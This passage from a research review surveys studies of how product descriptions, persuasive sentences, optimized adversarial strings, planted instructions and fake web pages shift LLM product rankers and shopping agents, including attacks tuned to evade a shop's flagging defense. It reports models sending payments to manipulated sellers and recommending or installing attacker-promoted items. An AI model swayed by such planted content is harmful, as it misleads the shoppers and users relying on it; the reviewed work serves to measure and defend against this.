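The researchers then optimized three of the adversarial instructions, plus the authoritative one as a control, to gain rank while avoiding flags. On average, the share of flagged rewrites fell by 60 percentage points and the rank improved by 2.2 places. The flag rate for the superlatives instruction fell from 100% to less than 8%, and its effect on rank with GPT-5 improved to a gain of 0.5 places. By then it no longer asked for superlatives, and all three adversarial instructions had drifted toward neutral, factual-sounding prose.

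Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this simple defense, better content wins rather than manipulation. The evidence that better content wins is incomplete, because their faithfulness check didn't cover the optimized attacks and a ranker that sees only the listing can't easily distinguish a true specification from a false one written in the same calm tone. The results are better evidence that overt hype fails when the shop has warned the model about it.

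### C-SEO Bench and the value of coming first

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested similar edits on video games, books and retail goods from Amazon. Each query came with about ten products, and the ranker recommended the best five. The researchers tested seven of the older GEO methods, a technical-terms rewrite and two methods of their own. One of their own methods combined seven style edits, and the other put a structured summary before the unchanged description.

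For comparison, they also left the text unchanged and moved the product to the top of the prompt. The table shows how many places a single seller gained on average, with GPT-4o mini as the ranker.

| Change | Retail | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary added in front | +0.36 | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Seven style edits combined | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Simpler language | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
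| Quotations | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Statistics | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| No edit, but first in the prompt | +2.77 | +1.89 | +1.60 |

Only the summary (for retail goods and games) and the combined edit (for retail goods) produced statistically significant gains. Coming first in the prompt raised a product's rank almost eight times as much as the best edit did in retail, and more than eleven times as much for books. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the ranker, no edit produced a significant gain. All ten lowered the average retail product's rank, while coming first still raised it by 1.6 places.

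Some products moved more than the averages suggest. The summary left 61% of retail products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. A seller who used it would most likely see no change, but their product would be twice as likely to rise as to fall.

Puerto and colleagues also tested the methods on questions about news, debates and general topics, and none helped significantly. Adding statistics lowered a source's rank by an average of 0.8 places in debates and 0.5 in general web questions.

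A seller can't set its product's position in the prompt, but the wording of its listing may affect the shop's search results. *E-GEO* and *C-SEO Bench* keep the set of candidate products fixed, so they would miss this effect. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most research on GEO has this limitation, including newer methods that infer a reader's likely queries and fit the text to one or more of them.

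### Nine methods on 480 Amazon searches

Yu and colleagues tested the original nine GEO methods on a harder task. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the description of the last product returned by each of 480 Amazon searches, once with each method. The same model ranked the products. The product reached the top three in 7.1% of searches without a rewrite and in 7.1% to 8.7% with one, depending on the method.

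The highest figure, for simpler language, amounts to about eight more products out of 480. Rewrites improved the product's rank in 11% to 16% of searches, but even these figures may overstate the effect of rewriting. A product that starts near the bottom has much more room to rise than to fall, so random variation between answers would also produce some improvements.

Dishonest rewrites did no better than honest ones. The five methods that Yu and colleagues classed as fabricating or inflating put the product in the top three for 7.5% of searches on average, compared with 7.9% for the four they classed as legitimate. Fabricated reviews worked far better in the same researchers' tests, but an optimizing loop had revised those reviews using the ranker's responses. Adding a single invented quotation or statistic without that feedback had almost no effect.

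### A revised title in a mock store

The seller experiment by Allouah and colleagues measured purchases instead of ranks. The researchers ran 200 trials, had GPT-4.1 revise the text of one of the eight products, and then ran 200 more trials with the same sequence of product orderings. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the store, the product's features and every product's share of the baseline sales, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The prompt asked for changes to the product's title, although the paper calls the result a new description.

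An ordinary edit to the mousepad's title raised its share by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1. The original title already described the product as non-slip, waterproof and made of imitation leather, but these words were scattered among several synonyms for "desk pad". The new title put them near the front and added the word "large". It raised the mousepad's share by only 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Gemini increase could easily be due to chance.

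Only a quarter of the category-model combinations changed significantly, so the table separates the large gains from the rest. The last column is calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that they weight the categories equally.

| Shopping model | Average change in share (points) | Large gains | Average of the other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | Toilet paper +15.4, phone cover +9.0 | −0.5 |
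| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 | Mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 | Phone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 | +1.0 |

Two categories account for nearly all of each model's average gain. The successes also differ between models, and only the phone cover appears twice. A seller who doesn't know which model its customers use couldn't count on any of these gains. But a seller who can measure sales could keep a new title if it works and go back to the old one if it doesn't, so a rewrite may be worth more to that seller than the average suggests.

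### Why the studies disagree

Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the original GEO study to the difference between how much a model writes about a source and how early it mentions the source. That is plausible, but it can't explain why the results of the experiments on products also differ from one another.

The weak results in *C-SEO Bench* and the test on 480 Amazon searches may be partly due to the model that rewrote the descriptions. Both used GPT-4o mini, whose rewrites lowered products' ranks with all five rankers in *E-GEO*. A stronger model would probably have done better, though even the best ones in *E-GEO* raised products by little more than half a place.

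Wording could also matter more in the mock store. Its agent saw no detailed product pages, so the title was most of the text it had, and the buyer had stated no preferences. In *E-GEO*, the buyers described their needs at length and the rankers read full listings. A clearer title might be enough to get the $199 Elm chosen when a buyer asks only for a good coffee machine, but no honest rewrite can make it a good match for a buyer who asks for one under $50.

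Wording should matter most when the products are otherwise the same. Kong and colleagues had ChatGPT rank six versions of each fictional product, with identical specifications and prices. The original version's average rank was 5.9, where 6 is last. This probably overstates what a real seller could gain, because the originals came from a simple template and the rewrites changed customer reviews as well as descriptions. Amazon's sellers have usually polished their listings already, and their competitors sell different products at different prices.

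## Single persuasive sentences and their value in price

A seller can add one sentence to an otherwise unchanged product description, such as a best-seller claim or an expert's endorsement. One sentence is often enough to decide the choice between two otherwise identical products, so measuring how large a disadvantage it can offset is more informative. Buecheler and colleagues measured the price premium a sentence could offset. With GPT-4o as the shopper, a strong best-seller claim on a coffee machine offset a premium of about 15%, while a low-stock notice offset about 1.5%.

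### How to put a price on a sentence

The method, price-equivalent auditing, has five steps:

1. Take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and with neutral descriptions of similar length.
2. Add one sentence, called a cue, to one product's description.
3. Ask the model which product it would recommend. Each twin carries the cue in half the trials, and the product with the cue comes first in half of them.
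4. Raise the price of the product with the cue in steps, from 0% to 26% above its twin's, and run 24 trials per pair at each of the eight price levels.
5. Find the premium at which the model picks the product with the cue only half the time.

If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue at a premium of g, then

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

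Suppose two identical coffee machines cost $100 each, and one carries a best-seller claim. In this invented example, the model picks that machine every time at $100, 60% of the time if its price rises to $112, and 40% of the time at $118. Linear interpolation between the last two points gives a 50% share at $115. Without the claim, each machine would get half the choices at $100. The claim's price-equivalent is therefore 15%, because the seller can charge $15 more and keep the same share.

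If the share is still above half at a 26% premium, the result is only a lower bound. If it is already below half at equal prices, the cue hurts the product and the price-equivalent is zero or less.

The main audit covered 113,472 trials with seven models and two product categories, headphones and coffee machines, though only GPT-4o was tested on coffee machines. Each category had six pairs of products.

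### What each sentence was worth to GPT-4o

| Sentence added to the product | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number-one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in that kind of product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.5% |
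| Has a printed serial number | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Kept by 9 in 10 buyers (twin: returned by 1 in 10) | 22.3% | over 26% |
| Chosen by 25% of shoppers (twin: by 1 in 4) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Among cues that led GPT-4o to choose a product almost every time at equal prices, the price premium each was worth varied widely. The low-stock notice, for instance, was worth no more than a remark about a serial number.

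The value of a popularity claim jumps somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 customers. The sentence with the larger number also calls the product a best seller, so the number may not be the only reason for the jump. In the one pair of headphone listings that the researchers print in full, both products already have 4,400 ratings, so a claim of 1,000 customers adds almost no information.

A longer description might make the model more likely to recommend a product, regardless of its content. To test this, Buecheler and colleagues gave the twin a neutral sentence of similar length. The best-seller claim was still worth a premium of 10.6% on headphones and 11.2% on coffee machines, while the difference between two neutral sentences was worth less than 1%. Most of the premium therefore comes from the claim's meaning.

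The effect of an expert recommendation on GPT-4o also depended on the expert's field. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% in price, but one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%.

The sentence about buyers who keep the product won fewer trials than the low-stock notice at equal prices, but its share fell very slowly as the price rose. In the researchers' fitted curves, the response to price was about a tenth as steep with these sentences as with none. Much of the 22.3% therefore seems to reflect reduced sensitivity to price, which a test at equal prices can't detect.

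### Why the price depends on the model

In the simplest model of the choice, the price-equivalent is a ratio:

price-equivalent = δ / λ

Here δ is the strength of the cue's effect on the model's choice, and λ is the model's sensitivity to price. If a model is barely sensitive to price, even a weak cue will have a large price-equivalent. Buecheler and colleagues therefore measured how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical headphones, with no cue on either. The second column shows the result at a 10% price difference, and the others show price-equivalents for headphones.

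| Model | Chose the pricier twin | Best seller, 10,000 | Number one, 100,000 | Experts | Kept by 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | over 110% |
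| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Nova Micro kept choosing the best seller at more than twice the price of an otherwise identical product. But it barely responds to price, so the figure doesn't mean that the claim influenced it more than it influenced GPT-4o. GPT-4o's large values are more informative because it almost never chose the more expensive product without a cue.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks resistant partly because its 1.8% price-equivalent comes from averaging the choices for all six pairs before finding the halfway point. The price-equivalents for individual pairs range from zero to over 26%, with a median of 10.0%, so a seller of one product could do far better or worse than the pooled figure.

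Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The researchers tested it in an additional 49,824 trials. At equal prices, it always chose the product with the strong best-seller claim or the expert endorsement, but it stopped doing so when that product cost about 2% more. Only the claim of 100,000 customers still swayed its choice. The results also depended on the input format. In an earlier run that supplied the same coffee machines as structured data, the strong best-seller claim was worth a premium of more than 26%, compared with 1.6% in a chat prompt.

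### Position, phrasing and combinations

Position bias affects these figures even though the trials balance the order. For GPT-4o, an expert endorsement was worth 25.7% in price on the first product shown and 13.1% on the second. Buecheler and colleagues also measured the value of the first position alone, using identical products with no cues. It was worth about 1% for GPT-4o, 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro.

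The value of the strongest best-seller claim ranged from 16.4% to 24.7% depending on how the question to GPT-4o was worded. When a model wrote a strong best-seller claim and a low-stock notice into twelve truthful versions of one full description, the price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. The ranking of cues and their rough size are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The researchers tested all eight combinations of a popularity claim, an endorsement and a low-stock notice, using neutral sentences to keep the length constant. They found no sign that the cues strengthened or weakened one another, but with six pairs they could have missed a moderate effect.

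For each of five pairs of headphones, the researchers measured how much each of nine persuasive sentences was worth in price, then retested the best one in new trials. The best sentence was always an expert endorsement. In the new trials it was worth about 22% on average, compared with 9% for the average sentence.

### The same effects in stars and discounts

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested persuasive text for an invented skincare brand competing with a famous one. With identical specifications, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. Adding authority claims, such as a fabricated clinical trial, raised this to 73% on average across GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. Popularity claims raised it to 51%, and low-stock notices to only 12%.

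They then used a separate experiment to estimate what real advantage would have produced the same win rate. The authority claims were worth about 0.17 stars, a 15.3% price cut or 1.9 times as many reviews. These conversions are rough because the win rate jumped at the smallest advantage they tested and then flattened out, so a small error in the win rate can become a large error in stars or dollars. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this conversion by testing the sentence against the price in the same trial.

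Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, used lists of ten invented products with different prices and ratings, including the coffee machines from the early string experiments. They asked six models for recommendations 100 times per condition. Adding a sentence that called a machine the customers' most popular choice raised its recommendation rate by an average of 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Those averages exclude machines whose rate didn't change significantly (four of the ten for Mistral Large 2), so the average gain across all machines would have been smaller.

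For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a popularity claim made up for a rating about 0.27 stars lower. That is a large difference in a catalogue where nearly every machine is rated between 3.9 and 4.8.

The researchers also compared a real price cut with an advertised one. They either halved a machine's price or kept the price and had a model rewrite the description to advertise a discount, typically about 26%. For all six models, the advertised discount significantly changed the recommendation rate of more machines than the real cut did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, advertising a discount raised the rate by an average of 37 points across five machines, while halving the price raised it by an average of 1.3 points across three. The buyer had named no budget, and a model may treat a low price as a sign of low quality. When a request included a price limit, the models mostly sorted by price.

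Effects were smaller on real Amazon listings for laptops and pet toys. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a popularity claim raised the recommendation rates of three laptops from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13%, and from 12% to 32%. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that real descriptions are longer and already full of sales language, so one more claim stands out less.

### When the products differ

ABxLab, the test system behind *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, changes web pages just before an agent reads them. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. The experiments used 50 product pairs and ten short sentences as cues, including endorsements, popularity claims, a one-hour deadline, offers and two unfavorable remarks. An unfavorable remark about one product counted as a cue for the other. The table shows how many percentage points a cue added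 to a product's chance of being chosen, for six of the 17 models and for people.

| Shopper | Original prices and ratings | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | – | – |

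GPT-5 and o3 mostly followed the star rating when ratings differed, but cues easily swayed them when ratings and prices were equal. Tests with otherwise identical products may therefore overstate how much a sentence would affect recommendations in a real shop.

The paper concludes that agents are much easier to influence than people. These sentences did sway GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 much more than people, but they swayed o3 slightly less than the human participants on the same products. The human figure is also imprecise, because it comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each and weren't spending their own money.

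The most effective sentence named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site. A buy-one-get-one-free offer came second and a best-seller claim third. Telling the agent that its user distrusted experts almost eliminated the effect of endorsements, while telling it that the user valued experts made it follow endorsements nearly every time.

None of this shows that the buyer ends up with a worse product. Testing that requires tasks with a known right answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind StealthRank, built 200 such shopping tasks for *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*. In each task, one product met every requirement in the request and the others each missed one, such as a color or brand. They then added a cue to one of the weaker products. The table shows how often each model chose the right product before and after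 the cue was added.

| Model | Claim of large sales | Invented prestigious brand | Flash sale or low stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86.5% → 76.5% | 86.5% → 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 55.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 72.0% → 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 66.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% → 71.0% | 89.5% → 84.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |

Claims of high sales lowered accuracy the most for every model, though sale notices lowered GPT-4o's almost as much. The newer Gemini was no more resistant than the older one. Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without any cue varied from 72.0% to 93.5% between tests.

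The same team tested the effect of a larger quality gap, but in recruitment rather than shopping. When the weaker candidates missed one of three requirements, an endorsement cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. When they missed two, accuracy stayed at about 99%. A seller whose product is clearly wrong for the buyer would probably gain nothing from such an endorsement.

### Sentences that backfire

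Filandrianos and colleagues found that every model recommended a product less when its description was rewritten to say that it was available only to selected customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recommendation rate fell by an average of 30 points for nine of the ten coffee machines and 45 points for all ten cameras. Low-stock notices also tended to hurt products, especially those that had ranked high. Buecheler and colleagues found the same effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the product with a low-stock notice in only 19% of trials when prices were equal.

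This may be sensible, because a members-only product is a poor suggestion for someone who isn't a member, and a product that is about to sell out may be gone by the time the buyer clicks.

Exaggeration can also fail. When Chu and Hou wrote their authority claims at three strengths, the invented skincare brand won 14% of the time with the subtle version on Claude Sonnet, 55% with the moderate one and 9% with the aggressive one. Adding a popularity claim to the moderate version cut the rate to 21%. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, responded more as the claims grew stronger or more numerous. A seller who doesn't know which model will process the listing therefore can't tell whether a bolder claim will help.

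### When yielding to a cue is a mistake

A true sales figure is evidence about a product. Suppose there are equal numbers of good and mediocre coffee machines, and 30% of the good ones and 10% of the mediocre ones have sold 10,000 units. If all the sellers of those machines advertise the figure and no one else does, a machine with the claim has a 75% chance of being good, so it is reasonable for a model to favor it. But if half of the remaining sellers make the claim falsely, it appears on 65% of the good machines and 55% of the mediocre ones, and the chance falls to 54%. The claim's value as evidence therefore depends on whether anyone checks it.

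Buecheler and colleagues treated every cue as true, but their models had no way to verify the cues. For sales figures and endorsements, the price-equivalent combines a reasonable response to information with any excess trust in the seller. The experiment can't separate the two, so a 15% premium for a best seller doesn't by itself prove bias. Taking a free second item when two products have the same price and rating, as ABxLab's agents often did, isn't clearly an error either.

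Rewording the same fact is a better test. GPT-4o passed when the wording changed only the format of a number, treating 25% and 1 in 4 alike. It failed when one product's text gave the share of buyers who kept it and the other's gave the share who returned it, although both described a 10% return rate. Because of that wording, it would have recommended a $120 pair of headphones over an equivalent $100 pair. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev gave the wording no value, so a model can follow the rest of the comparison without being swayed by it. The wording could still carry some information, since a seller who chooses to mention returns may be hinting at a problem.

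The errors that Tang and colleagues found are harder to excuse, because a blue coffee machine doesn't meet a buyer's request for a red one, however many people have bought it.

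## Whether results carry over to other models and live products

Suppose the Elm's seller finds a text that moves the coffee machine to first place in a test. The test shows that the text works with one model, one prompt and one set of rivals. In a real shop, up to four things may be different:

1. Another model ranks the products.
2. The shop words its ranking prompt differently.
3. The catalogue contains other products and other kinds of descriptions.
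4. A live service adds its own search, page-reading software and filters, and can change them at any time.

Researchers have measured the first three fairly well in the laboratory. The evidence on live services is much thinner.

### Fifteen methods on the same products

In GEO-BENCH, the broadest comparison, Nimase and colleagues applied 15 methods to the same 729 target products from five datasets, then ranked the results with four language models. Three methods optimize strings using the model's weights. Two have a language model write a sales passage, either in one attempt or with a tree search that queries the ranker. The other ten rewrite the description in a set style. Every ranker received the same prompt, in which the buyer asks only for a kind of product, such as a blender.

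The table shows the normalized rank gain. The last column is for a cross-encoder, which scores each product separately.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string search (one dataset only) | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| RAF strings | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank strings | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.115 |
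| One sales passage, no feedback | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Tree search with ranker feedback | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| Style edits combined | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.143 | −0.103 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.149 | 0.106 | −0.029 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.051 |
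| Summary added in front | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.146 | 0.085 | 0.288 |
| Four other rewrites (range) | −0.01 to 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.04 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the main ranker, the tree search would move a product up about 1.6 places in a list of ten, the combined rewrite about 1.1 places, and a StealthRank string about a quarter of a place. Five of the six strongest rewrites beat both RAF and StealthRank by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the large number of comparisons. The tree search's lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant, and the two methods performed almost equally when GPT-4o mini was the ranker.

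The combined rewrite gained more in Nimase and colleagues' study than in *C-SEO Bench*, although GPT-4o mini wrote the text in both. In *C-SEO Bench*, with GPT-4o mini also as the ranker, the rewrite raised retail products by 0.18 places. Nimase and colleagues' gain of 0.082 is about 0.7 places in a list of ten. Part of the reason may be that they used shorter descriptions, which leave a rewrite more room to add something. They cut the descriptions in one dataset to 200 characters at most and used a shortened version of another.

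### Why the model's weights didn't help

The three string methods gained the least, even though they had the most access to the model, optimizing their strings on Llama-3.1-8B's own weights. Each method optimized its strings for its own prompt, but the benchmark scored them under a different one. RAF's target was even narrower, because it searched for text that makes the model begin its answer in a particular data format. Product order can't explain the weak results, since all three methods shuffled the list during optimization.

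The effect of rewritten product text depends less on the surrounding words. "Heats up in 40 seconds" means the same thing after almost any instructions, so it can still sway a model that favors fast products.

The tree search was the only method that tested its drafts under the scoring prompt. This gave it information the string methods lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that weights are useless to a seller. A direct test would optimize strings under that same prompt, but Nimase and colleagues did not run one. RAF also gained 0.18 on one dataset under the unfamiliar prompt, so changing the prompt doesn't always destroy a string's effect.

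A seller who queries a shop's model can test a text under the shop's real prompt, even without seeing that prompt. Having the weights of the same model doesn't make this possible.

The tree search's texts kept most of their effect on Qwen and Mistral, but those rankers received the same prompt wording as Llama, so the test does not show whether the texts work with other prompts. The live test by Pfrommer and colleagues gives better evidence on prompts. Passages written for GPT-4 Turbo raised products on Perplexity's Sonar by almost three places.

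### The order of methods transfers better than their size

Nimase and colleagues compared the rankers using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the methods in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94 for each pair of language models. The size of the methods' gains varied much more than their order. The combined rewrite gained 0.082 with GPT-4o mini (about 0.7 places in a list of ten) and 0.279 with Mistral-7B (about 2.5 places).

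The results also depend on which model writes the text. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the combined edits instead of GPT-4o mini, the gain with Mistral dropped to 0.165. With Qwen as the ranker, the added summary went from a gain of 0.085 to a loss of 0.027.

A seller could therefore use a free open model to find out which kind of text tends to work, but not how far the Elm would rise in a particular shop. Even the first use is uncertain with current models, because all four rankers are small models from 2024 and their agreement may not extend to larger ones. *E-GEO* included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as rankers, and rewrites by the same model often helped with one ranker and hurt with another.

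The cross-encoder, which estimates how well one text matches one request, ranked the methods differently from the language models, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.59. A summary that repeats "coffee machine" at the start improves the match, which fits its gain of 0.288. Quotations add words that have little to do with the request, and they lowered the product's rank. The StealthRank strings may have done well because they repeat the product's name. A language model that reads all ten descriptions together can compare the products' claims, so a quotation from an expert may help.

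This matters if a shop uses a cross-encoder to select candidates and a language model to rank them. Quotations could then help the Elm in the final ranking but make it less likely to be selected as a candidate. GEO-BENCH didn't test the two stages together.

### Some catalogues hardly move

Text written for the Elm can't be reused for a camera, so a method transfers to another catalogue if it works as well on the products there. The table shows the gains on each dataset with Llama-3.1-8B.

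| Method | Ragroll | RewriteToRank | C-SEO Bench | LLM Rank Optimizer | STSData |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Style edits combined | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Quotations | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| StealthRank | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| RAF | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The ranking of methods was less stable across datasets than across models, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.89. For example, RAF looks strong on Ragroll but harmful on C-SEO Bench.

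STSData contains the catalogues that Kumar and Lakkaraju released with their early string experiments, and the RAF and StealthRank papers reported their large effects on the same kind of data. Under the shared protocol, no method gained more than 0.063 on STSData. These results don't support the expectation that invented products are the easiest to promote because the model has no other information about them. STSData has only three lists and LLM Rank Optimizer has four, so chance could account for some of the difference.

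### Resistance in a simulated market

GEO-BENCH's models only rank products, while those in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also search, negotiate and pay. In its simulated market, assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents sell on behalf of invented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulated ones: fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about rivals, and two planted instructions of different strength. They counted how many of three possible payments the manipulated business received.

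Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of the texts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly stable, although the stronger planted instruction had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. A planted instruction often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulated business. The two open models also paid a business more often when it falsely claimed awards or popularity.

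Another open model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulated businesses very little, but it rarely managed to pay anyone. Its low score therefore isn't evidence of resistance.

A model that resists manipulative text can still choose badly. In a separate test, all the models strongly favored the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. A seller might therefore win by replying faster than its rivals, even if its fake awards have no effect on the model.

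The models in this experiment are from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them. The results show that models differ greatly, but they are a poor guide to which current model is safest.

### When several web pages agree

An assistant that searches the web can read pages a seller has planted in several places. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models available in May 2026. They wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, legal matters and consumer technology, each of which could lead to a product or service recommendation. For each request, they saved real Google results, replaced one or three of the top ten with invented pages, and checked whether the model's answer recommended the attacker's product.

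They tried six versions of the attack on each request, for 264 attacked cases per model, and also ran 44 cases with clean results. The table shows the success rate for eight of the models.

| Model | All attacks | Hidden instruction | One fake authority | Three sources that agree | Three sources that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
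| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 2.3% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

False evidence worked far more often than hidden instructions, which almost never worked. When the researchers put a false claim instead of a command in the same hidden parts of the page, the success rate with Gemini 3 Flash rose from 2.3% to 18.2%. In 15% of the failed attacks that used three sources citing one another, the answer still moved noticeably toward the attacker's aim.

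In another test, with Gemini 3 Flash, one page recommending the product succeeded 39% of the time, two different-looking sources succeeded 55% of the time, and three succeeded 77% of the time. Repeating a single source made little difference, and the pages' position in the search results had no significant effect. These rates don't apply to a shop where the model reads only the catalogue, because the seller controls just one listing there.

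A model's resistance can also disappear in a different task. Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models to recommend add-ons for a software agent and planted three sources that promoted a fictitious one. Less than 1% of the main attacks had worked on GPT-5.4 mini, but here it gave the command to install the fictitious add-on in all ten cases. In a similar test, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18.

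One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 mini searched little in the main test and relied on what it had learned in training, which would help less with unfamiliar software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every fictitious add-on, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with clean search results. Attackers can therefore have a low success rate partly because a model tends not to recommend anything.

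The software around the model also affects the results. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, the success rate of the fake authority rose by 31.8 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same change lowered it by 11.4 points. Testing a model on its own may therefore overstate or understate the effect in a product built on it.

All the success rates apply to cases where the attacker has already got its pages into the top results. GPT-5.4 mini was both one of the tested models and the judge of the answers, though its verdicts on a sample agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.7.

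### What is known about live consumer products

In early live experiments from 2024, Nestaas and colleagues tested Bing and Perplexity, and Pfrommer and colleagues tested Perplexity. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the service which pages to read. Later experiments usually send requests through an API, the interface companies offer to software developers, because it's easier to automate than the app or website shoppers use.

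An audit from September 2026 shows how different the two can be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same shopping questions to the consumer version and the API moments apart, then compared the websites displayed as sources. They measured the overlap as

overlap = (websites in both answers) / (websites in either answer)

The average overlap between the consumer version and the API was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of the difference is ordinary variation, because repeating a question in the consumer version gave an overlap of only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. But the consumer version and the API differed more from each other than two runs of the consumer version did.

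In the consumer version of ChatGPT, 56.7% of the displayed websites were editorial or product-review sites, while its API displayed manufacturers' websites more often. An experiment that changes a seller's page and tests it through the API might overstate how much that page affects ordinary shoppers. The displayed sources are only a partial guide to what ChatGPT retrieves, since its API retrieved about 37 pages per question on average and cited about three.

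The audit's results show why manipulation would be hard to test on a live product, though the audit didn't test it. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, the recommended products overlapped by only about 18% on average, partly because ChatGPT wrote the same product's name in different ways. If ChatGPT recommended the Elm in 20% of answers and a new description raised this to 30%, a researcher would need about 290 answers for each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Changes in the search results during the test could still distort the comparison.

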